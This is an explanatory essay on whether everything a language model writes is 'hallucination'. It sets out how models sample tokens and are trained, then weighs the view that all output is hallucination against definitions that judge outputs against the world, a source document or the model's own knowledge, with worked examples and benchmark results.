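# Whether all language model output is hallucination

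## How a language model produces a sentence

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by picking one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some of what they write reads well but is false, and most people in the field call such statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong.

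Some researchers and writers argue that a model produces its true sentences in the same way as its false ones, so all of its output is hallucination. Others use the word only for output that fails to meet some standard, and a third group would not apply it to language models at all. The disagreement depends on a few facts about how a model generates text and how its developers train it.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

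A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, developers run an algorithm over a large sample of text to find the chunks of letters that occur most often, and these become a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, gives the typical size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Some models fall outside that range. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 32,768 for Mistral Large 2. Most common words are a single token, while rarer strings are split into several. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K.

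Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising the number *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The network's computation at this step ends with these probabilities, before any word is chosen.

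A much simpler procedure then picks the token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to rolling a die. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) removes chance altogether but produces dull and repetitive text. Sampling from the full list produces some strange sentences, because there are so many very improbable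 tokens that one of them is chosen fairly often. Most deployed systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature for outside programmers to 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and several leading models now reject any other setting. These adjustments change how often less probable continuations appear, but they add no information about which continuation is true.

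The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The formula also works in the other direction, so any assignment of probabilities to whole texts implies a next-token probability at every point. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, statistically and leaving computation aside, the "autocomplete" description of a language model matters no more than the fact that human speakers produce one word at a time. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" therefore describes the form of its output, but not what the network computes to get the probabilities.

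### Pretraining

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers have the model compute a distribution for the next token at every position in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Motif 3* (2026), for instance, reports using about 12.5 trillion tokens.

At each position the training program compares the distribution with the token that really comes next, and charges the model a penalty, called the loss:

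loss = −log p(the real next token)

If the real text continues with "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", at 0.08, the loss is 2.53. A probability of 1 for the real token would give a loss of 0. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses over a document add up to the negative log of the probability of the whole document. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo write the training objective this way in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026).

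Nobody has to label the text for this training, because the next token serves as the correct answer, where "correct" means only that it came next. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short account of research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI stresses that the statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false. The loss is calculated the same way for a sentence from a chemistry textbook as for one from a conspiracy forum. A corpus of this size contains many errors and half-truths.

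Facts still affect the weights a model learns in pretraining, but indirectly, through the regularities they leave in what people write. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can only get a low loss on such sentences by giving high probability to "2" and to "Virginia Woolf". Where the training text is mostly accurate and repeats a fact, the model has to get the fact right to predict the text well, and the information ends up stored in the weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as opposed to information that the user supplies in the prompt.

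### A capital and a birthday

The examples here are two sentence openings, "The capital of France is" and "Mirela Tosk's birthday is". Mirela Tosk is an invented person who represents anyone the training text rarely or never mentions. The probabilities below are also invented.

| After "The capital of France is" | Invented probability | After "Mirela Tosk's birthday is" | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
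| Paris | 0.95 | 1 January | 0.006 |
| a | 0.01 | 14 March | 0.003 |
| the | 0.01 | 15 March | 0.003 |
| all other tokens together | 0.03 | each of the other 362 dates | about 0.0027 |

A date takes more than one token, so the probability of a birthday is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, the model might give "March" a probability of 0.09 and then "14" a probability of 0.033, so the probability of "March 14" is about 0.003.

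The left-hand distribution has one sharp peak because Paris appears in this position over and over in the training text, and predicting anything else would have led to a high loss. In the right-hand distribution, nearly all of the probability goes to dates, because dates follow "birthday is" in the training text. But nothing in the text favours one date much over another, so the model minimises its loss by spreading the probability almost evenly among them. Kalai and colleagues prove that arbitrary facts like these lead to errors after pretraining even when the training text contains no errors.

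The sampling procedure then draws a continuation at random according to these probabilities. It almost always yields "Paris" in the first case and some date, say 14 March, in the second. The reader sees "Mirela Tosk's birthday is 14 March", which is as fluent and definite as the sentence about France. Greedy decoding would not help, because it would return 1 January every time, and if the probabilities are accurate, that answer is wrong in 994 cases out of 1,000.

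The model scored the options, converted the scores into probabilities and picked at random in both cases, but the probability distributions differed. The difference isn't visible in a single finished sentence, but it shows when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and the real date is in autumn. A nearly flat distribution would produce this kind of scatter. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, even when asked repeatedly, and the training text mentions that date many times.

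### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has gone through pretraining only, continues the text it is given. If the text is a question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second question, as on an exam paper. Jurafsky and Martin show how to get an answer by formatting the text as a quiz, with the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by a label marking where the answer goes. "Charles" is then a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable token after that.

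Most people use assistants, which developers make by training base models further, a stage called post-training. Developers first continue with the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. Then they change the training criterion. In one common method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the one they preferred. More generally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates complete responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate process, in which developers first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using example responses and then reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

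Reinforcement learning matters to this dispute because its scores can depend on whether an answer is right, which can provide something like the truth labels that pretraining lacks. How much the scores depend on correctness is determined by what the developers choose to reward, and human raters may well prefer a response for its tone.

A chat assistant still generates text one token at a time. The chat program joins the developer's instructions and the user's message into one long text, with markers to separate them, and the assistant continues that text. When the assistant searches the web, the program adds the pages it finds to the text, and the assistant continues from there. When a "reasoning" model works through a problem before answering, it generates the working by sampling tokens too.

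Post-training can also make an assistant more likely to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, which includes refusing harmful requests. The relevant kind here is saying "I don't know" when information is missing. A model generates "I don't know" the same way it generates "14 March", as a string of tokens with a probability. A base model will rarely produce it after the words "Mirela Tosk's birthday is", because people who write those words usually go on to give a date. Post-training can shift most of the probability from the possible dates to "I don't know".

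Language models vary greatly in how often they give false answers. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two were right about equally often, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

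### Calibration

Whether an assistant could abstain at the right moments depends partly on whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of many answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them should be correct. Kalai and colleagues compare such a model to a weather forecaster, a comparison that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

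Calibration differs from accuracy, as the invented birthday shows. Suppose that for many obscure people, a model gives each date a probability of about 0.003, and the dates it samples are right about three times in a thousand. The model is then perfectly calibrated, even though nearly every birthday it writes is false.

Base models tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering all those probabilities would reduce its loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. To test this on free-text answers, they sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's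 confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones. Many of the assistants were poorly calibrated, usually overconfident.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training affects these probabilities on multiple-choice questions, using six open-weight models available in both base and assistant versions. They grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share of options that were correct. From base model to assistant in its usual chat format, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the average gap grew from about 6 percentage points to 22. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, but OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4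 also showed the gap growing after reinforcement learning. Post-training thus enables an assistant to say "I don't know" but tends to distort the probabilities that would show when to say it.

The model used the same procedure to write the sentence about Paris and the sentence about 14 March, with weights learned mostly from text that wasn't labeled true or false, but it drew the two sentences from very different distributions. If the procedure determines what counts as hallucination, then either everything a model writes is hallucination or none of it is. Only some of it is hallucination if the definition depends instead on the difference between the distributions, or on one sentence being true and the other almost certainly false.

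## The view that every output is a hallucination

Some researchers and writers classify output by the procedure that produces it, and they conclude that everything a model writes is hallucination, a position called the all-output view here. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, gave it its best-known wording in a post on X on 9 December 2023. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted the opening lines, in which Karpathy calls the models "dream machines". In Karpathy's description, a prompt starts the dream, the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People only call the result a hallucination when it is false, but by his account the model is then doing what it always does.

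Karpathy also compared the model with a search engine. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he said a model is "100% dreaming" and has a hallucination problem, while a search engine is "0% dreaming" and has a creativity problem. The search engine can only return existing documents, so it never produces anything new.

People quote the second half of the post less often. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports that Karpathy grants there that people really want an assistant that doesn't hallucinate. An assistant is a larger system with a language model at its centre, and Karpathy thinks assistants do have a hallucination problem that developers should fix. His suggestions include supplying relevant documents with the question, comparing several answers to see whether they disagree, and letting the assistant use tools. For assistants,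 he returns to the ordinary sense of "hallucination", meaning an error that engineers can make rarer.

His distinction between the model and the assistant is less clear than it seems. Some of the improvement comes from parts outside the network, such as a search tool, but post-training changes the network itself.

### Other statements of the view

The technology writer David Weinberger holds a stricter version. In KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, he writes that every word from a language model is a hallucination, although most of what chatbots say happens to be true. He compares the model to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert where there sometimes are oases. He finds "fabricated" less apt because the model fabricates true answers in the same way as false ones. He also finds "mistake" misleading, as it would be for a wrong answer from someone who took a true-or-false test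 by flipping a coin.

Weinberger doesn't think the true answers are luck, though. Most human writing contains truth about the world, and even a novel like *Don Quixote* has a real country and real windmills in it. Those truths affect which words occur together, and the model learns those patterns.

Andrew Glassner, a computer graphics researcher and the author of a textbook on deep learning, is more concerned with how companies and the press use the word. In *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, he imagines a chatbot for a corner grocery, trained on a short list of produce. Asked which apples are in stock, it names Granny Smith, Honeycrisp and "Upright Harold", a variety that doesn't exist and appears nowhere in the training data. People began to call such inventions hallucinations. Glassner finds the metaphor evocative, but he objects that it obscures how the chatbot produced "Granny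 Smith", which was also by predicting the next word, with no mechanism to determine whether the word refers to anything real. He compares talk of occasional hallucinations to a person saying "Sometimes I eat pancakes" when they eat nothing else.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, comes to the view from research on planning. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities, researchers argue* notes. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) contrasts language models with databases, which store records and return them exactly. A model instead reconstructs a likely completion word by word, which he calls approximate retrieval. In his slides for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, he claims that all models ever do is hallucinate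 completions that resemble their training text. He argues that rewording the prompt doesn't change this. A new wording may bring out the correct answer, but only a user who already knows enough to recognise that answer can tell when to stop rewording.

Another version describes hallucination as a model's default state. The training text contains true stories, fantasies and lies, and "true", "false" and "dream" are just more words in it. A model can learn how those words relate to other words, but it has no contact with the world to check them against. On this account, we should expect a model to produce text that fits the language, but making that text agree with the facts takes extra work. Scott Alexander uses the idea of a default in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, writing that an AI starts out hallucinating 100% of the time and that companies reduce the rate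 in post-training. The figure makes most sense as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, since a base model already gets the capital of France right.

In *What are AI hallucinations?*, published in June 2026, the Australian education consultant Leon Furze restated the argument that all output is hallucination. He still uses "hallucination" for errors because readers search for the word, but he argues that a model never produces "the truth in the first place", even when its answers are correct. He credits the linguist Emily Bender with the point that good and bad outputs differ only to the people who read them. Bender would drop the word, because hallucinating is a kind of perceiving and she holds that a language model perceives nothing.

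Furze also writes that true and false sentences are "the same act performed on the same probabilities". The act is the same, but the probabilities are not, since "Paris" and "14 March" come from very different distributions. Furze's own explanation of errors depends on this difference, since he says that models are reliable about facts that the training text repeats often and unreliable where the text is thin or contradictory.

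### Four claims

These writers run together several claims that need separate arguments:

1. The same procedure produces true and false outputs.
2. Nothing in that procedure checks whether an output is true.
3. A false output is therefore no malfunction.
4. Hallucination therefore cannot be removed.

The claim about a single procedure is plainly correct if "procedure" means computing scores, turning them into probabilities and sampling a token. The claim is more doubtful if it means that the network does the same type of internal computation whether its output is right or wrong. Researchers can test that by looking inside models, but none of the statements above includes such a test.

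The view is also correct that the basic generation step compares nothing with the world. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives a broader reason for thinking that outputs can't be meaningfully told apart, which is that "there is no algorithm for truth". But people can check particular claims without a general method for deciding what is true. A program can check a sum, and a lawyer can look up whether a court case exists. An assistant with a calculator or a search tool can make some of these checks before it answers. Furze calls such tools guardrails around a process that hasn't changed. That is a fair description of the network, but the user gets an answer from the whole system, including the tools.

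Neither of these two claims implies the other. A single procedure can include a check, as when a newspaper has the same fact-checker review every article but still prints some errors. Someone who answers history questions from half-remembered films and geography questions by tossing a coin uses two procedures, and neither includes a check.

### Whether the same process makes the same kind of thing

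Even if both claims are true, they don't by themselves imply that all output is hallucination. That conclusion also requires the premise that everything produced by the same process is the same kind of thing. Clocks are a simple way to test this premise.

Suppose a stopped clock and a running clock both show three o'clock at three o'clock. Both are right, but the stopped clock would have shown three at any other time, so it is useless for telling the time. Here it makes sense to classify the clocks by how they work and ignore that they agree.

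Two running clocks of the same make can work the same way even if one is set correctly and the other is set twenty minutes fast. Neither has a part that compares the hands with the real time, yet only the first clock shows the right time. Their shared mechanism doesn't mean that both clocks are wrong, or that showing the wrong time is all a clock does. They differ in how somebody set them, which an account of the gears leaves out.

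So the all-output view needs models to resemble the stopped clock, with true answers that are right only by coincidence. Weinberger's desert traveller fits that description. Philosophers call it a veridical hallucination when someone hallucinates a thing that happens to be there. It still counts as a hallucination because the traveller would have seen an oasis even if there had been nothing but sand. (Weinberger's own definition is narrower. He calls a hallucination an experience that one takes to be veridical but that isn't, which would rule out the true ones.)

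The same test gives different results for the sentences about Paris and the birthday. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, people would have written about Lyon as the capital, and a model trained on their text would answer "Lyon". If Mirela Tosk had been born in July instead of March, the model would assign the same probabilities to the dates, because nothing about her birth reached the training text. "Paris" therefore depends on the facts, through what people wrote about them, whereas "14 March" wouldn't depend on her date of birth even if it happened to be right.

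A birthday that a model gets right by luck is like a stopped clock at three, while "Paris" is closer to a running clock that somebody set, because its accuracy depends on the model's sources. This isn't fully reliable, since a model would also repeat an error that most of its sources shared, but so would a person who learned geography from them. Weinberger acknowledges this dependence when he says that the truth of most output is no accident. That is hard to reconcile with his example of oases, whose presence in the desert doesn't affect what the traveller sees.

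### From process to malfunction

*LLMs don't hallucinate* (2024), an essay from the British software consultancy Scott Logic, makes the most careful argument that a language model isn't malfunctioning when it produces a falsehood. It starts by observing that people use "hallucination" in several senses, but always for something abnormal. If a behaviour is abnormal, some unusual condition should explain why it happened, and some mechanism should prevent it the rest of the time.

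A picture that falls off its hook meets both conditions, because something went wrong, perhaps a bent nail, and the hook normally holds the picture up. Six sixes in a row from a fair die meet neither. The chance is only 1 in 46,656, but nothing has gone wrong with the die, and no mechanism normally prevents that result. The essay argues that a language model's falsehoods are like the sixes, because they often disappear when the user changes the wording slightly or asks again, and because training rewards a plausible next word whether or not it is true. The essay concludes that true and false outputs are "causally indistinguishable", and that "bullshit" describes all of them better than "hallucination" does.

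The comparison with dice works for a single draw from a flat distribution. If a model gives 14 March for an obscure person's birthday on one attempt and 3 July on the next, there is no special reason why it gave either date. The comparison works less well for the overall pattern. A die that shows six on 95 throws out of 100 is weighted, and the weighting needs an explanation. So does the fact that a model is almost always right about capitals and almost always wrong about the birthdays of obscure people. The explanation is how often the training text states the fact. The two kinds of answer therefore differ in their causes, even though the model is not malfunctioning in either case.

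The argument also assumes that a thing malfunctions only when its mechanism stops working as usual. But a clock that is twenty minutes fast works as usual and still fails to tell the correct time. If a language model's only job is to produce plausible text, a fluent falsehood isn't a failure, but it is if the job is to answer questions. Karpathy's post uses the first standard for the bare model and the second for the assistant. So the claim that a falsehood isn't a malfunction depends on a view about what the system is for, as well as on facts about how it produces text.

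### From malfunction to permanence

Even if a language model isn't malfunctioning when it produces falsehoods, that alone doesn't mean the falsehoods can't be removed. A petrol engine normally produces loud exhaust noise, for example, and a silencer removes most of it. If falsehoods are normal for language models, developers can't remove them by repairing a broken part, but they may still be able to change the models so that they normally produce fewer.

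Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It would be useless, but it would make no errors, even if it chose its tokens in the usual way and checked nothing. The argument therefore leaves out two steps needed to show that falsehoods are inevitable: assuming that the model must answer a wide range of questions, and then showing that it can't know or work out all the answers.

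Some researchers have offered proofs of that sort, but with a different definition of hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define it as erroneous output. They imagine a function that gives the one correct answer to every input, and count a model as hallucinating when it fails to reproduce that answer. A correct answer such as "Paris" is not a hallucination by this definition, so anyone who cites the proof to support the all-output view is using the word in two different senses.

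If "hallucination" just means output, it cannot be removed, for the trivial reason that removing it would leave no output. Glassner illustrates this with an imagined diet of only pancakes, which leaves nothing to eat once the pancakes are taken away. This is certain, but it does not imply anything about how many false sentences next year's models will write.

People who hold this view differ more than their slogans suggest on whether the problem can be fixed. Karpathy wants hallucination in assistants fixed. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Kambhampati said there is no way to guarantee that what a model generates is factual, and he recommended pairing models with verifiers, either people or other programs. He thought the inevitability proof seemed accurate but too broad to explain particular errors, since models also hallucinate in response to simple requests.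 Furze doubts that the problem can be solved with the current type of model, but he also says that error rates have fallen a great deal and will fall further, and that models will learn to say "I don't know" once they are rewarded for it. By "not solvable" he means that the system will go on generating probable text and somebody will always have to check it, which is compatible with falsehoods becoming rare.

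### Whether the word still distinguishes anything

The main objection to the all-output view is that if "hallucination" covers everything a model writes, the word no longer distinguishes some outputs from others. People who ask whether an answer is a hallucination want to know whether they can rely on it, and a "yes" that applies to every answer doesn't help them. The word also becomes useless for comparing models. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini gave far more wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but by the all-output definition both models hallucinated 100% of the time. Even the newer model's many abstentions would count, because it also produced the words "I don't know" by sampling tokens. To ask why one model errs less, researchers would need another term for false answers, and that term would serve the same purpose as "hallucination" does now.

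Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, a specialist in teaching people to check online information, who calls the term "nearly worthless" in discussions of language models. Caulfield says it used to describe one strange and mostly unhumanlike behaviour, but people now apply it to any mistake a model makes. The all-output view stretches the term further, to include correct answers.

Defenders can reply that they are trying to correct a false belief, not to separate right answers from wrong ones. Glassner objects to the impression, which he finds in marketing and the popular press, that a chatbot normally reports reality and occasionally slips into a different mode. He says he does not object to specialists giving the word a narrow technical meaning. Furze worries that people who think of a model as trying to tell the truth and occasionally failing will wait for a version that finally gets it right,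 instead of getting into the habit of checking its answers.

The reply has some force. Even when "hallucination" covers every output, the word still distinguishes a language model, which composes new text, from Karpathy's search engine and Kambhampati's database, which return stored text. That difference matters to anyone who assumes that a chatbot looks up its answers. But a search engine can return a page full of errors and a model can compose a correct sentence about Paris, so the method doesn't determine whether the output is true. Calling the method hallucination suggests that the output is false or at best accidentally true, which the method alone doesn't establish. "Generated" would describe the output without that suggestion.

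False answers come from the same procedure as reliable ones, so there is no faulty component for engineers to replace. But false answers have causes that reliable ones lack, such as thin coverage in the training text. It is therefore also a mistake to take "it's all hallucination" to mean that every answer deserves equal suspicion.

Some of the advice that accompanies the view relies on those differences. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025), a well-known writer on software design, reports the opinion of Rebecca Parsons, a former colleague, that language models produce only hallucinations, some of which people find useful. Fowler infers that users should ask a model the same question more than once, and at least three times if the answer is a number, because the variation between the answers is informative. This is because a model's answers vary more on some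 questions than on others. Three different numbers give the user good reason to distrust all of them, but three identical ones are weaker evidence that the number is right, since a model can repeat the same error every time.

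## The view that hallucination is failure against a standard

Most researchers who try to measure hallucination define it without reference to how the model produced a sentence. For example, OpenAI's definition, from Kalai and colleagues, is "plausible but false statements generated by language models". "The capital of France is Paris" is plausible and true, so it isn't a hallucination. "Mirela Tosk's birthday is 14 March" is plausible and almost certainly false. If the date happens to be right, the sentence isn't a hallucination, even if the model guessed it.

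On this version of the failure view, an output is a hallucination only if it fails against a stated standard. The best argument for it is that "hallucination", like "late", describes a relation. A train that arrives at 10:05 is late if it was due at 10:00 and early if it was due at 10:10. Nobody could tell which by studying the engine, because lateness is a relation between an arrival and a timetable. On the failure view, hallucination is likewise a relation between an output and a standard, so outputs are not all hallucinations just because the same process produces them.

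The technical use of "hallucination" involved a standard from the start. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026), researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to summaries containing material unsupported by the original document. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), hallucination is the opposite of faithfulness, or consistency with the source. Even Glassner's story of the grocery chatbot relies on a standard. People singled out "Upright Harold" and not "Granny Smith" because no apple called Upright Harold existed or appeared in the training data.

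### A world, a view and a conflict policy

Translators, summarisers and builders of chatbots had different standards in mind, and they often left them unstated. Liu and colleagues propose a general definition that makes the choices explicit. It has three main parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as the truth for the task. Formally it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue) and rules about which combinations can occur. W can be a document, a database, a chess position or the real world.
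- The view function, V, picks out the part of W that the model can see, such as the documents in the prompt.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when sources disagree.

W and P together give a truth function, T, which labels any claim true, false or unknown. An evaluator splits the model's output y, written in response to an input x, into a set of separate claims, C(y). The output is a hallucination relative to W and P if at least one of those claims is false:

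y is a hallucination ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

The condition doesn't mention tokens, probabilities or training.

Liu and colleagues begin with the example of Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage in which Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. If W is the passage, this reply is false and therefore a hallucination. If W is the real world, the reply is true and not a hallucination. The answer "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite results because it is true in the passage but false in the real world. An evaluator who puts both the passage and general knowledge into W needs P to settle which overrides the other, but none of these choices changes the model's computation.

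In another example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no documents. The model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for masterful novels about alienation and surrealism. W is the real world, with a rule that the official Nobel records determine the winner. V is empty because the model has only its parametric knowledge. P gives real-world facts priority over the model's memory. Liu and colleagues extract two claims from the answer. It is true that Murakami writes novels on those themes, but false that he won, because Jon Fosse did. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

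The model sampled both claims in a single run, yet the definition distinguishes between them. The empty V also shows that, under this definition, a model can hallucinate about something it had no way to look up. V matters more for the remedy, since a search tool gives the model access to more information.

### One answer under three standards

Most definitions in use adopt one of three standards: the world, a source supplied with the question, or the model's own knowledge. An invented case shows how much they differ. Suppose a user gives an assistant a staff profile with two facts in it, that Mirela Tosk lives in Paris and that her birthday is 3 July. The profile has the birthday wrong, and it is really 22 March. The assistant's training text ends in 2023. Asked for a few sentences about her, it writes:

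"Mirela Tosk lives in Paris, the capital of France, which last hosted the Summer Olympics in 1924. Her birthday is 3 July. She studied chemistry and has two brothers."

Tosk has no brothers. She did study chemistry, but neither the profile nor the training text mentions it, so the assistant made a lucky guess.

| Claim | Against the world | Against the profile | Against the model's own knowledge |
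|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in Paris | passes | passes | passes |
| Paris is the capital of France | passes | fails | passes |
| Paris last hosted the Summer Olympics in 1924 | fails | fails | passes |
| Her birthday is 3 July | fails | passes | passes |
| She studied chemistry | passes | fails | fails |
| She has two brothers | fails | fails | fails |

The answer contains three hallucinations when judged against the world, four against the profile and two against the model's own knowledge. Only the brothers count as hallucination under all three standards.

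OpenAI's definition uses facts about the world as the standard. The assistant therefore hallucinates when it correctly copies a birthday from a faulty profile, and when it gives an Olympic date that was still right when its training text ended. The guess about chemistry does not count as a hallucination.

In the profile column, the source must support every claim, so a true statement can be a hallucination, as the remark about the capital of France is here. This rule suits a doctor who wants only a summary of a consultation, though it seems perverse in conversation. In *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, even the true statement "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the passage describes water as having a smell. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar standard to two customer-service cases. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, while Klarna's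 assistant correctly answered a programming question from general knowledge instead of the company's designated content. The paper's formal framework treats both as the same failure, though only the invented policy would mislead a customer.

The choice between these two standards greatly affects measured hallucination rates. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three small open-weight models to questions that came with short reference answers. A human annotator checked the answers for factual correctness and marked 401 (45%) as hallucinations. The researchers then had larger language models judge the same answers. One of these, GPT-5.4, marked 778 (86%) as hallucinations when told to check faithfulness to the reference, and 430 (48%) when told to check factual correctness.

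Much of the gap came from correct answers that added true details missing from the reference. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such additions in a separate test, the share of correct answers wrongly marked as hallucinations fell from 53% to 23%. The count from Claude Opus 4.7, another judge, changed much less between the two sets of instructions, from 442 to 397. Judges can evidently apply the same instructions quite differently, so naming a standard doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it the same way.

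*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defends the third standard. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training text or with the prompt, and treats truth separately, as factuality. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 is wrong if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, but it isn't hallucinating. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris", it is hallucinating even though Paris is right. The distinction is useful because a model with outdated information needs new information, while one that makes things up needs to abstain more often.

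The standard has some strange results, however. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training text supports it, so a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a web forum it trained on isn't hallucinating. Outsiders also seldom know what a model's training text contains. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most leading models have trained on, and about things that don't exist. A model also doesn't retain everything it trains on. A narrower standard would compare its answers with what it has stored, and there is evidence that models sometimes store a correct answer but fail to give it.

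The philosopher Charles Rathkopf argues that training data is the wrong standard for science, where people value generative models for results that go beyond the data. If departing from the data were enough for hallucination, some discoveries would be hallucinations. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it misrepresents what it is about, nobody intended the distortion as a useful simplification, and the model introduced the error rather than inheriting it from its training data or input. Of the six claims about Tosk, only the one about her brothers qualifies. The model inherited the wrong birthday from the profile and the outdated Olympic date from the training text.

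Rathkopf's last condition makes the origin of an output matter, but only for separating some errors from others. A true claim does not meet the requirement of misrepresentation, so it is not a hallucination, whatever its origin. The condition is therefore not a concession to the all-output view.

### Claims that are hard to score

Definitions of hallucination conflict even when the standard is only a few facts. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, considers a program that must describe a cheap Italian restaurant from an input stating those three facts. One published scheme calls an output a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the input, and an omission if the input doesn't follow from the output. "A veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" then each count as both, although the Norwegian description contradicts the input and the veggie one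 might be true. A rival scheme separates contradictions of the input from additions that the input neither supports nor contradicts. It classes both "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" as additions, although the shorter description leaves out the cuisine and the price.

To combine the schemes, van Deemter checks whether the output follows from the input, whether the input follows from the output, and, if neither does, whether they contradict each other. An output can then match its input, be too weak, be too strong, be independent of it or contradict it. This resolves the restaurant examples, but it depends on knowing what follows from what. For example, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C. A checker who read "wall-to-wall sunshine" literally would reject it because the weather data doesn't mention walls. In a pilot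 study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encouraged annotators to ignore phrases like "amazing atmosphere", since a disappointed customer could hardly prove them false in court.

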